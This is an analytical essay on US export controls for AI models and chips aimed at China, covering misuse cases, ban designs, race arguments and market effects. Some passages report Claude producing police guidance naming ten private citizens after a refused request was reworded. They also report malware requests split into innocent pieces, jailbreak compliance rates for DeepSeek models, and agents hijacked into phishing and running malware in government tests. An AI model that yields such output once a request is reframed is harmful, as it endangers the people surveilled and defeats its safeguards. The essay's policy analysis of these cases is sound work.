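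Procurement evidence suggests that the Chinese military hopes to meet its demand for AI with Chinese models. In its policy paper, Anthropic says the People's Liberation Army is procuring DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but Reuters found something similar in *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025), its review of research papers, patents and purchasing records. It counted a dozen army tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Tenders show what the army wants to buy, which may differ from what its soldiers end up using, but the demand looks real.

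### What an American model adds

The main difficulty for this argument is that withholding Claude protects nobody if Chinese police and soldiers can do the same things with DeepSeek or Qwen.

An episode from October 2025 supports the objection. The law-enforcement user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI found some of the campaign's memes and videos online, but hardly anyone had looked at them. The user also claimed that teams in the province had been experimenting with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines.

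Supporters can reply that these users went to some trouble to use American models when they could have downloaded Chinese ones for free. The designer of the radar-jamming software had a model running on an internal network and still used Claude alongside it, which suggests Claude was better at something he needed. But this is weak evidence of how much better, since people also go to trouble for small conveniences. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of malicious users who combine several models.

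How much a government gains from having the best model probably depends on the task. Scoring news articles for political sensitivity or translating a sermon doesn't require the best model, and a slightly worse one can make up for its errors with volume. Breaking into a defended network takes a long chain of steps, and one mistake can end the attempt. In a British and American test in July 2026, with their safeguards off, the strongest closed models completed a 32-step simulated intrusion six or seven times in ten, while the open-weight Kimi K3 completed it once. This argument for export controls is therefore much stronger for hacking and weapons engineering than for reading people's posts.

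Surveillance software can keep working after its developer loses access to the AI model that helped build it. In Mali, a consultant who apparently worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to engineer a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards, with no check that its users had a court order. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the ban did not affect the finished system, which runs on local models on the customer's own machines. A few months of access to a good coding model gave the service a tool it can use for years, which is a good reason to refuse access in advance rather than ban users after they are caught.

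Safeguards inside the model offer some protection, but not enough to rely on. An Iranian user building malware had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, but got further by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces. In a Chinese case, Claude refused to write a report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for work to suppress unrest and dissent. After the user reworded the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to control.

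Opponents of a complete cut-off can also argue that hosted access allows monitoring, since Anthropic learned about the Taiwan scenario only because the man who wrote it was using Claude. But Anthropic found out after he had been through many versions of the software, so he had already benefited from the access. Monitoring would be a better reason to allow access if the company usually caught such people early.

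### Complicity

The argument from complicity does not depend on how much difference the model makes. A locksmith who knowingly cuts a key for a burglar has helped with the burglary, even if another locksmith would have cut the key. Likewise, the availability of Qwen would not excuse an American company that knowingly sold its model to a police bureau for tracking petitioners.

This works best where the supplier knows the customer and the purpose. In the cases above, OpenAI and Anthropic did not know whom they were serving, and they closed the accounts when they found out. They were more like a hardware shop that sells a crowbar to a stranger. Ignorance becomes a slightly weaker defence each year, because a company that has already described dozens of such customers in its own reports should expect more. It is fair to expect the company to look harder for them, though not to recognise every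 one.

Complicity is also mainly a reason for the supplier itself to refuse, and doesn't alone justify a government in stopping every other supplier. A licensing system partly connects the two, because when BIS approves a sale to a security agency, the United States has itself authorised the supply. That would be a strong reason to deny such a licence, but it doesn't explain why a hospital in the same country should need one. The same reasoning also applies to supplying a democratic government that uses a model for unlawful surveillance.

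### Countries or end users

A ban on everyone in China covers about 1.4 billion people, few of whom work for state security. It denies the models to a doctor in Chengdu who wants help with a rare disease, and to a dissident who wants to translate a foreign article or prepare an asylum claim. If the ban is meant to protect people from their government, there should be a good reason for cutting them off from a useful tool.

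Some supporters would answer by restricting particular end users rather than the whole country. The American rules on military-intelligence users already work this way. The government could extend them to police bureaus, army institutes and their contractors without closing the doctor's account. The argument from complicity fits this approach well, since it condemns only supply to people the supplier knows, or should know, are doing harm.

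Those who favour bans by country reply that nobody can draw up a list of the users to block. The operators in Anthropic's cases included two undergraduates in Hunan helping to run an espionage operation, a freelance team in Russia designing a drone swarm, and the lone consultant in Mali. The Iranian malware author used free accounts spread over sixteen one-person organisations. Checking customers against a list of ministries would have found none of them. With a country-wide ban, the company doesn't have to guess who is behind an account.

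A ban by country requires the company to know where the customer is, and state operators are good at hiding that. Anthropic already excluded China, Russia and Iran from its service, yet users from all three appear repeatedly in its report, often behind VPNs or rented American servers. A ban can hurt ordinary users more than the officials it is meant to stop, because an intelligence contractor has the money and motive to get round it, while a doctor with a busy clinic may give up.

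Country lists also leave out governments that behave the same way. Anthropic links one influence operation, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates, which is outside the arms-embargo group. The operation involved about 300 fake influencer accounts and testimony ghost-written for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Another user was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, apparently for an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company with customers in the region. A rule based on the purpose of the work would cover both cases, but enforcing it would depend on someone detecting them.

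A company can also restrict tasks. Anthropic's biology filters let one researcher, who was planning to adapt bird flu to mammals, use only its weakest models. The company judged those models' help to be mostly clerical. This worked without any list of countries or agencies, and most people never ask for help engineering a virus. Surveillance would be much harder to filter, because the police use the same functions as everyone else. A model that refused to summarise posts about the Tiananmen Square massacre would be useless to a censor, but also to a student who wanted to know what had happened.

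## The case that an authoritarian state must not reach strong AI first

Supporters of export controls also argue that if some country will soon have strong AI, and the first to get it can dominate the others, then which government gets it first matters far more than which police bureaus use Claude today.

The argument comes in several versions, but most of them rest on six premises:

1. Strong AI may arrive within a few years.
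2. The first country to have it will gain a large advantage over the others, perhaps a lasting one.
3. An authoritarian government with that advantage would use it to entrench itself at home and coerce other countries.
4. China is close enough to get there first.
5. Denying China American models, their outputs and compute would widen the American lead.
6. A wide lead would let the leading country build strong AI more carefully.

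Premises 1 to 4 describe a danger, and premise 5 gives a way to reduce it. Premise 6 is for people who fear strong AI no matter who builds it and might otherwise want everyone to slow down.

Nobody has to be certain of all this to support controls. Someone who gave each of the first five premises a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of all five at about 17 per cent. Those odds could justify considerable sacrifice if the alternative might be foreign domination, though the controls would have drawbacks whether or not the premises were true.

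Premises 4 and 5 are in tension because they require China to be close enough to win, yet dependent enough on American technology that denying it access would hold it back. To reconcile them, Anthropic argues that China's talented developers have kept up by getting around the chip controls and distilling American models.

### How soon, and how large an advantage

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), describes strong AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks it could be only one or two years away, but that it could also take considerably longer. As evidence, he cites a decade of steady improvement from more compute and the fact that models now write much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on the next model. A year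 earlier, he thought strong AI was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027, according to an extract in the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

Whether chip controls would work also depends on when strong AI arrives. Amodei wants to withhold chips because China is several years behind in making advanced ones in quantity, and he expects the critical period to fall within those years. If strong AI took until 2045, China would have nearly two decades to build its own chip industry, and today's controls might have little effect on who developed strong AI first.

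Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made the boldest case for a decisive advantage. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), imagines billions of automated scientists packing a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would be worth at least twenty or thirty years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner puts the gap between Iraq and the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War at about that size. In a ground war of 100 hours, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and between 20,000 and 50,000 people. (The coalition had also bombed the Iraqi army for more than five weeks beforehand.)

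He thinks a lead of a couple of years could even overcome nuclear weapons. Better sensors might find submarines, tiny drones might sabotage launchers, and robot factories might turn out thousands of interceptors for each missile. Amodei is less confident. He only doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold, but considers the stakes too high to rely on it. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* treats both views as versions of one claim, that AI could give a superpower a "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined that term for an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination.

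The advantage might last because strong AI would help build its successor. Amodei fears that whoever starts this loop first could keep pulling away from a rival only slightly behind. He and Aschenbrenner are both extrapolating far beyond anything observed, and Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow progress.

### What an authoritarian government would do with it

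A government using today's models still needs officers to make arrests. Aschenbrenner expects strong AI to remove that limit. A ruler could have robotic police and soldiers that obeyed him perfectly, so he would no longer need to fear a coup or a popular revolt. Unlike past dictatorships, this kind might never end. Amodei adds that AI could read all of a country's electronic messages and detect disloyalty before people had organised, while armed drones followed every citizen.

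Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he prefers democracies because they preserve ways of correcting mistakes, such as experiment and competition. A permanent dictatorship would fix one set of values in place even if they turned out to be terrible. This argument is appealing, but it applies equally to a democratic government that escaped its own checks, which Amodei ranks as the second most serious threat, behind the Chinese Communist Party.

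China would need to be ahead of other countries in AI to coerce them, but it could make its rule at home permanent even if it got strong AI second. Amodei accepts that rival powers could balance one another while each still repressed its own people. An American lead might therefore protect Taiwan, but it would only delay such repression inside China unless the United States used its lead to prevent it.

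### What supporters would do with a lead

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear that the Americans will win the race to strong AI. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share some of the peaceful benefits, and in return China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous technology. He expects China to agree because it would know that it had lost.

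His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, but the history is less encouraging than he suggests. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it alone had the bomb. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when both countries already had large arsenals.

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposes a coalition of democracies that would seek "robust military superiority" and slow its adversaries by withholding chips and chipmaking equipment. It would also share the benefits of AI with a growing number of countries that supported its strategy. *Why we (don't) need export control*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, quotes this passage and objects that the coalition would in practice mean the United States alone. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark writes that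 Amodei and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, call the strategy an "entente". He thinks it would harm American security.

In January 2025, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American models in some respects, at lower cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei (2025) denied that this undermined the case for chip controls. He contrasted a world in which both countries had strong AI with one in which only the United States and its allies did.

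Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, did not think it would be safe for China to match the United States in AI. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes his prediction that China could put more talent and money into military uses and, helped by its industrial base, take a commanding lead. He argues that if China couldn't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have strong AI, at least temporarily. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes his hope that they could make this lead last. The poster of the LessWrong extract objects that China could steal the first models. Aschenbrenner had the same fear, so he wants American developers to secure their weights before anything else.

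In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang worry that rivals would try to stop any country that neared dominance in AI. Rivals could sabotage its AI projects by hacking them or, if that failed, by attacking the data centres. They call the resulting stalemate Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They also want tight control of chips and model weights, but largely to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states.

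This is a problem for premise 2, because the more decisive the advantage looks, the more reason China has to attack before the United States gets it. Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first. He hopes that offering a deal would prevent a last-ditch attack, but China would have to trust the offer.

Some of what Amodei proposes would make that trust harder to earn. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposes delaying authoritarian AI by only a few years. But Amodei also wants democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within, and he raises the possibility that people cannot accept autocracy once strong AI exists. A Chinese leader who thought the coalition meant to bring down his government would have little reason to accept its terms.

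### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028* came out in May 2026, while President Trump was visiting China (ThePrint, *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028*, 2026). *2028* describes two possible futures. In one, Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and curbed distillation, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. When an American developer makes a breakthrough that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030.

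In the other scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China gains ground even with slightly worse models by adopting them faster across its economy and armed forces and by selling cheap, adequate models to poorer countries.

Anthropic describes a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line. The contest is over who has the best models, who adopts them fastest, whose technology other countries use and who stays politically stable. This view is more cautious than Aschenbrenner's idea of a single decisive victory, and it fits the ordinary experience that rivals catch up. But Anthropic also hopes to "lock in" the American lead, and predicts a cycle in which the lead attracts allies who strengthen it. If that cycle worked as well as Anthropic hopes, the contest would have something like a finish line.

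The scenarios are not evidence that controls work, because Anthropic pairs strict controls with a wide lead and loose controls with a narrow one. It leaves out a future in which strict controls fail to hold China back, and one in which the United States stays far ahead without them. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of treating its beliefs as doctrine and ignoring contrary evidence. That is somewhat harsh, since Anthropic calls estimates of the gap uncertain and answers the objection that scarcity makes Chinese developers more inventive. But the scenarios give a reader who doubts premise 5 little reason to reconsider.

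### Why a close contest discourages caution

Suppose an American developer has a model that seems ready, but three more months of tests might reveal a serious fault. If the best Chinese developer is 18 months behind, the American developer loses some revenue by running the tests, but if the gap is one month, it may also lose its lead. The Chinese developer can reason the same way, so both may skip the tests, even though each would prefer that both run them. Anthropic warns that governments may also hesitate to require such tests for fear of falling behind.

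Aschenbrenner thinks developers may need to pause for six months at a critical moment to make sure they can control what they have built. If a rival kept going during the pause, a country that started two months ahead would end up four months behind, while one with the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for would still be 6 to 18 months ahead. Amodei likewise describes the lead as a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building strong AI more carefully.

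But the time can improve safety only if somebody uses it for that, and Premise 2 gives the leader a strong reason not to. If a few months could decide who dominates the world, a lead is more valuable, but a government will also be very reluctant to give up six months of it.

America's lead over China may not give individual companies time to be cautious, because each company decides when to release its own models. A developer 18 months ahead of DeepSeek may be only a few weeks ahead of another American developer, and no export control will relieve that pressure. Caution can also be expensive. Amodei says the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of its models. Not every AI company has such filters, and he worries that those that do could drop them to save money.

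He proposes a common legal framework for companies in democracies, combining industry standards with regulation. He admits that American policymakers have largely rejected even modest proposals of this kind. Trump's 30-day pre-release review is only voluntary. A month before he set it up, Anthropic estimated the American lead at several months or more, so the United States could have made a month of tests compulsory without losing its lead.

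Anthropic's own favourable scenario doesn't include much caution either. Democracies' lead gives them "breathing room" to set rules and norms, but nobody delays a model, and the lead keeps growing. The lead could grow even if democracies slowed down, provided controls slowed China more. Still, if the lead is mainly meant to allow time for safety, one would expect someone in the scenario to use that time.

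The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that the German project was far behind, which removed the scientists' original reason for hurrying, but work at Los Alamos continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, and hardly anyone followed him. The parallel is imperfect, because the war with Japan gave the American government another reason to continue.

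Supporters can fairly reply that a lead makes caution possible, even if it doesn't guarantee it. A president who wanted to require six months of tests would find it much easier with a two-year lead, because companies could no longer warn that China would win in the meantime. Governments have not used this benefit yet, but that alone seems a weak reason to dismiss it.

The reply depends on the assumption that the United States and China could not slow down together. Aschenbrenner thinks a safety treaty would be unstable, since either side could break it in secret and gain a decisive advantage within months. Amodei sees no way to enforce a general slowdown, though he thinks there is some chance of an agreement on biological weapons, because dictators don't want bioterrorism either.

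### How careful Chinese developers are

Which country reaches strong AI first matters more if Chinese developers take less care than American ones. The best-known evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST reports that when testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models.

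CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those based on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In the simulation, some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails or ran malware. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the American models in the evaluation were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4. OpenAI publishes the weights of gpt-oss, so the evaluation did not simply compare open models with closed ones.

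The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, was not neutral. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* quotes Commerce Secretary Lutnick's response that "American AI dominates". But researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had already reached much the same finding as CAISI. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's original R1 failed to block any of the 50 jailbreak prompts the researchers tried, while other leading models showed at least some resistance.

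Results for newer Chinese models vary more. In July 2026, NIST (2026) published CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The model seemed more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models. However, NIST reports that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models, and that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks.

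DeepSeek seems to have improved less. *Security Stress Test*, a May 2026 report from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused direct harmful requests but its safeguards failed almost completely under attack. Neo Research, in an article carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 resisted an old jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek's model. The article is a weak source, but it gives some reason not to treat DeepSeek as typical of Chinese developers.

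According to NIST, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations in the British and American tests. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the testers had switched off the closed American models' system-level safeguards, so the results don't show that American models would have refused more often.

Anthropic says that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI developers had published any safety evaluation results, and that none had published tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The others may have tested their models privately. China requires public AI systems to pass content checks before release, but a developer could pass those without testing whether its model can help someone make such a weapon.

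Most of these tests measure whether a person can misuse a model to get harmful help. Aschenbrenner's six-month pause is meant for a different problem, an AI system that its developers cannot control. A model could refuse every request for malware and still become uncontrollable once it was capable enough. Clement Neo, a co-founder of Neo Research, says that Western developers have invested more in alignment, which means making a model's aims match its developers' intentions, while Chinese developers have concentrated on capability. If he is right, this difference bears more directly on premise 6 than the jailbreak results do, but his claim is one researcher's judgement.

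If a Chinese developer published the weights of a strong AI, as several do with their current models, Beijing would have no monopoly to exploit, but terrorists and rogue states might also have access to the model. Anthropic thinks such a release is becoming less likely because Chinese developers increasingly do not release the weights of their best models.

### Who gains from the argument

Anthropic would face weaker competition if Chinese developers had fewer chips and could not learn from its models. It also wants the US government to promote American AI abroad, which would bring it customers. Aschenbrenner later founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to course notes from Aalborg University.

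These interests don't make the argument wrong. Seat-belt manufacturers profited from laws requiring seat belts, and the laws still saved lives. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell chips to China, so anyone who dismissed arguments from companies with a stake in the outcome would have to dismiss the best-known companies on both sides. Anthropic has also given up revenue by refusing Chinese-owned customers, although this helps protect its models from copying.

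Anthropic's commercial interest is a better reason to check the facts that only the company can see than to doubt claims anyone can judge, such as that a dictator would misuse strong AI. The case for cutting off Chinese developers' access to Claude depends heavily on how much they have learned from it, which hardly anyone outside Anthropic can check.

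## The objection that denial sends customers and allies to Chinese models

Many opponents of restrictions also want the United States to stay ahead of China, but they think it gains more influence by selling AI than by withholding it. On this view, a rule meant to keep a model from a laboratory in Hefei may hurt that laboratory less than it hurts American companies' standing with customers in other countries.

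### How a supplier gains influence

Suppose a bank in Jakarta is choosing a model to handle customer complaints. Its staff will spend months writing instructions and testing answers, and much of that work will suit only the model they pick, so they want a model that will still be available in three years. If they choose Claude, the bank's fees help pay for the next version. Local programmers learn to work with Claude, and the next bank can hire them.

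The bank's dependence also gives Washington some leverage, because it could threaten to cut the bank off. China has shown how well this kind of leverage can work with rare earths, which are metals used in motors and electronics. It refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). When Beijing restricted exports in 2025, carmakers abroad soon had to halt some production lines.

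If Washington denies a foreign bank access to an American model, the bank may buy one from Alibaba instead. A ban on sales to China helps Chinese developers even more, because it shields them from their best foreign competitors in their home market, much as a Chinese tariff would.

These benefits conflict, though. Washington has leverage only if it might cut the bank off, and a bank that expects to be cut off will avoid American models. After the rare-earth restrictions, the United States and its allies put more money into their own mines and refineries. A supplier that uses its leverage even a few times can't count on keeping a reputation for never using it.

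### Who makes the argument

Nvidia makes this objection about chips. In April 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang resigned on 12 November over a personal scandal and reports that Chinese intelligence had targeted him. Beijing denies targeting him. The board reinstated him on 23 November, according to Business Standard's *After 11 days as interim CEO, what lies ahead for Nvidia's Colette Kress?* He now talks about protecting American technology as well as competing, and Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang* says the company plans to add export compliance staff.

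David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said in 2025 that he would judge the AI race by market share. He warned that if the United States refused to sell chips to other countries, they would buy from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 extended the idea to software. It directed the Commerce Department to assemble "full-stack" export packages of chips, models, applications and standards for countries willing to join an American AI alliance. An executive order issued the same day created a programme to promote these packages. The plan also called for stricter enforcement of the chip controls against adversaries.

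Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, and Jon Rosenwasser, a former US intelligence official, apply this objection to AI models. They want American models to stay open to the world, but they accept that a model as good at hacking as Mythos could give a hostile actor a real advantage if its safeguards failed. James Lewis, of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), argues that misapplied controls mainly spur foreign competition. These critics are mostly concerned with customers like the bank in Jakarta, although Nvidia has also wanted to sell to ordinary companies in China. None of them proposes to equip the Chinese military.

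The revenue argument is currently weak for chips. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said that the November rule on rented compute would not change the company's forecast of 75 per cent revenue growth for the fiscal year ending in January 2028. She added that demand still exceeded supply, and that cloud companies which had planned to serve Chinese customers were largely finding others, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress says momentum intact after Jensen Huang drama*. While the shortage lasts, Nvidia can sell nearly every chip it can't sell to China to somebody else, so it loses little research money, though the worry that Huawei will get the Chinese orders remains.

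### After the June letter

The June 2026 order to Anthropic is the best test so far of how customers react. At the G7 summit that month, President Emmanuel Macron of France had lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to National Law Review, Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would damage American AI companies as well as the economies building on their products.

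French politicians on both the far right and the far left drew the same lesson. Jordan Bardella, on the right, called for support for Mistral, the leading French AI developer, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of a digital colony of the United States. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis says he thinks the order was not a weapon aimed at Europe. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everybody, including Americans. Christakis is probably right about the motive, but a French hospital that used Fable 5 still lost access to it, and he accepts that the dependence is real.

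Competitors saw an opportunity. The day after the letter, Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised borderless access. Sakana, a Japanese developer, promoted its Fugu Ultra model as free of "the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers to use open-weight models so they could control their own fate.

Graylin and Rosenwasser count the GLM-5.2 and Sakana launches, and a Qwen-based model from Rio de Janeiro's city government, as responses to the letter. The advertising could plausibly have been a response, but the models could not, because training one takes longer than a day or two. The advertising shows what sellers think customers fear, rather than how many customers have left. Lewis writes that European and Asian buyers are now looking for less erratic suppliers and that only China can offer an alternative, but he doesn't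 name any buyers who have switched. There is good evidence that the letter damaged trust but little evidence that American companies lost many sales because of it, perhaps partly because Fable 5 was back within three weeks and large buyers take longer than that to change suppliers.

Many governments had already begun to pay for "sovereign AI", meaning models, data centres or both under their own control. The letter strengthened their case, and CEPA's Elly Rostoum writes that allies have now seen Washington use access to AI as a tool of foreign policy. But few can become independent. National Law Review cites a count in which the 50 top-ranked foundation models all came from the United States or China, and every credible national plan still needs Nvidia hardware. South Korea reportedly dropped Naver, its largest internet company, from the national programme because it relied on components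 trained elsewhere.

Many sovereign models therefore start from someone else's open-weight model. The Emirates built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its national model, SEA-LION, to a Qwen base. Both chose Qwen in 2025, so the June letter can't have been the reason. More than a third of the sovereign projects that start from open models use American ones, and the United States could probably raise that share by publishing better models.

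Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on domestic machines, pool resources with their neighbours and keep open-weight models as a backup. A country that followed this advice would still buy from American companies but would be much harder to threaten.

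### What the 61 per cent counts

Graylin and Rosenwasser also point out that Chinese models now account for roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. They think American denial efforts may have contributed to this by pushing China to build cheap models and give them away.

The figure counts tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, rather than money. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) notes that tokens from premium suppliers cost 10 to 30 times as much. If the other 39 per cent of tokens were all American and cost ten times as much, American companies would receive about 86 per cent of the spending. Some Chinese tokens are free, and Dataconomy reports that giveaways inflated the count for the popular model MiniMax M2.5.

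OpenRouter's users are also unusual in that they are largely developers who like to compare models and switch between them. By the end of 2025, programming made up more than half of the traffic. The figures exclude companies that buy directly from Anthropic and people who use the ChatGPT app. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates the fast-growing platform's annualised revenue in July 2026 at $140 million, which is a small part of the AI market.

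Chinese models had already gained this share before the June letter. A study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open models rose from 1.2 per cent of usage in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent at times in 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. By 14 April 2026 CodeSOTA counted 52 per cent among the nine largest suppliers. Aigazine reported the 61 per cent figure at about that time, two months before the letter. Writers were still quoting it in July, so we can't tell from it whether the letter made anybody switch.

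Price explains much of the rise in the use of Chinese models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes companies moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones. Chip controls may have contributed indirectly. In March 2025, June Yoon argued in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models* that Chinese companies could sidestep American sanctions by giving their models away and letting developers around the world improve them on other hardware. This is plausible because a developer without enough chips to serve foreign customers can still let them run its models themselves. But Meta had no shortage of chips and still gave away its Llama models, so companies also have ordinary commercial reasons for openness.

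The closed American models have kept most of the revenue. Tunguz (2025), a venture capitalist, found that their suppliers could still charge high prices, even though open models were 10 to 100 times cheaper. Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had nearly nine-tenths of the enterprise market for model APIs. Both findings predate the letter, so they can't show whether it did any harm.

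A company can also gain influence without earning revenue. National Law Review reports that Qwen models have passed a billion downloads and are the base for roughly 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face. A student who learns on Qwen pays Alibaba nothing, but may well choose Qwen again when she starts a company. These figures are better evidence for the objection than the OpenRouter figure, but they concern open models, and American export rules have never stopped American companies from publishing those.

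### The H200 and Beijing's reluctance to buy

A change in US policy has tested the argument about protected demand. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. In January a BIS rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country. Kessler, the head of BIS, said the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

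Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then held up the imports. By early November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Kress did not explain why or say whether sales would resume.

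Beijing evidently agrees with Huang that customers come to depend on their supplier, which is why it doesn't want Chinese companies to depend on Nvidia. This weakens his case for selling to them. If China shelters its own chipmakers from Nvidia anyway, lifting American controls won't open the Chinese market, and the United States can't gain leverage from chips that China won't let in.

The episode also supports a different argument for the controls, that American chips would help Chinese developers a great deal. Chinese companies badly wanted the chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

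Graylin and Rosenwasser interpret Beijing's reluctance as a sign that China is not rushing to build strong AI, since a country that put having the best models above everything else would not refuse the better chip. But CNA also cites a July report that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, and wanted them to use Chinese processors for more of the everyday running of models. A government that wanted strong models soon and its own chip industry later might well ration the chips this way.

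### The GPS precedent

Over a longer period, allies may build their own alternative, as Europe did with satellite navigation. The United States built GPS for its armed forces and let everyone use it for free, but until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, with errors of as much as 100 metres. European governments worried about relying on a system that the American military could degrade or switch off. In 2002 they approved development of their own system, Galileo, although Washington had lobbied against it and had already stopped degrading the civilian signal. Galileo began offering services in 2016 and has cost more than €10 billion.

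Europe paid all that money even though the United States had never cut it off. Knowing that Washington could do so was enough, and a promise not to did not fully reassure Europe. In June 2026 Washington did cut off access, so one would expect the effect on allies to be stronger.

GPS kept nearly all its users after rival systems appeared, though the United States lost some leverage. Most new phones combine signals from several systems, including GPS, Europe's Galileo and China's BeiDou. European governments built Galileo rather than adopt a Chinese system. AI customers can likewise use several suppliers at once, as OpenRouter's users do. The main difference is speed, since a company with suitable hardware could download a Chinese model such as Qwen within a day, while Europe waited 14 years for a substitute for GPS.

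### Whether China is a safer supplier

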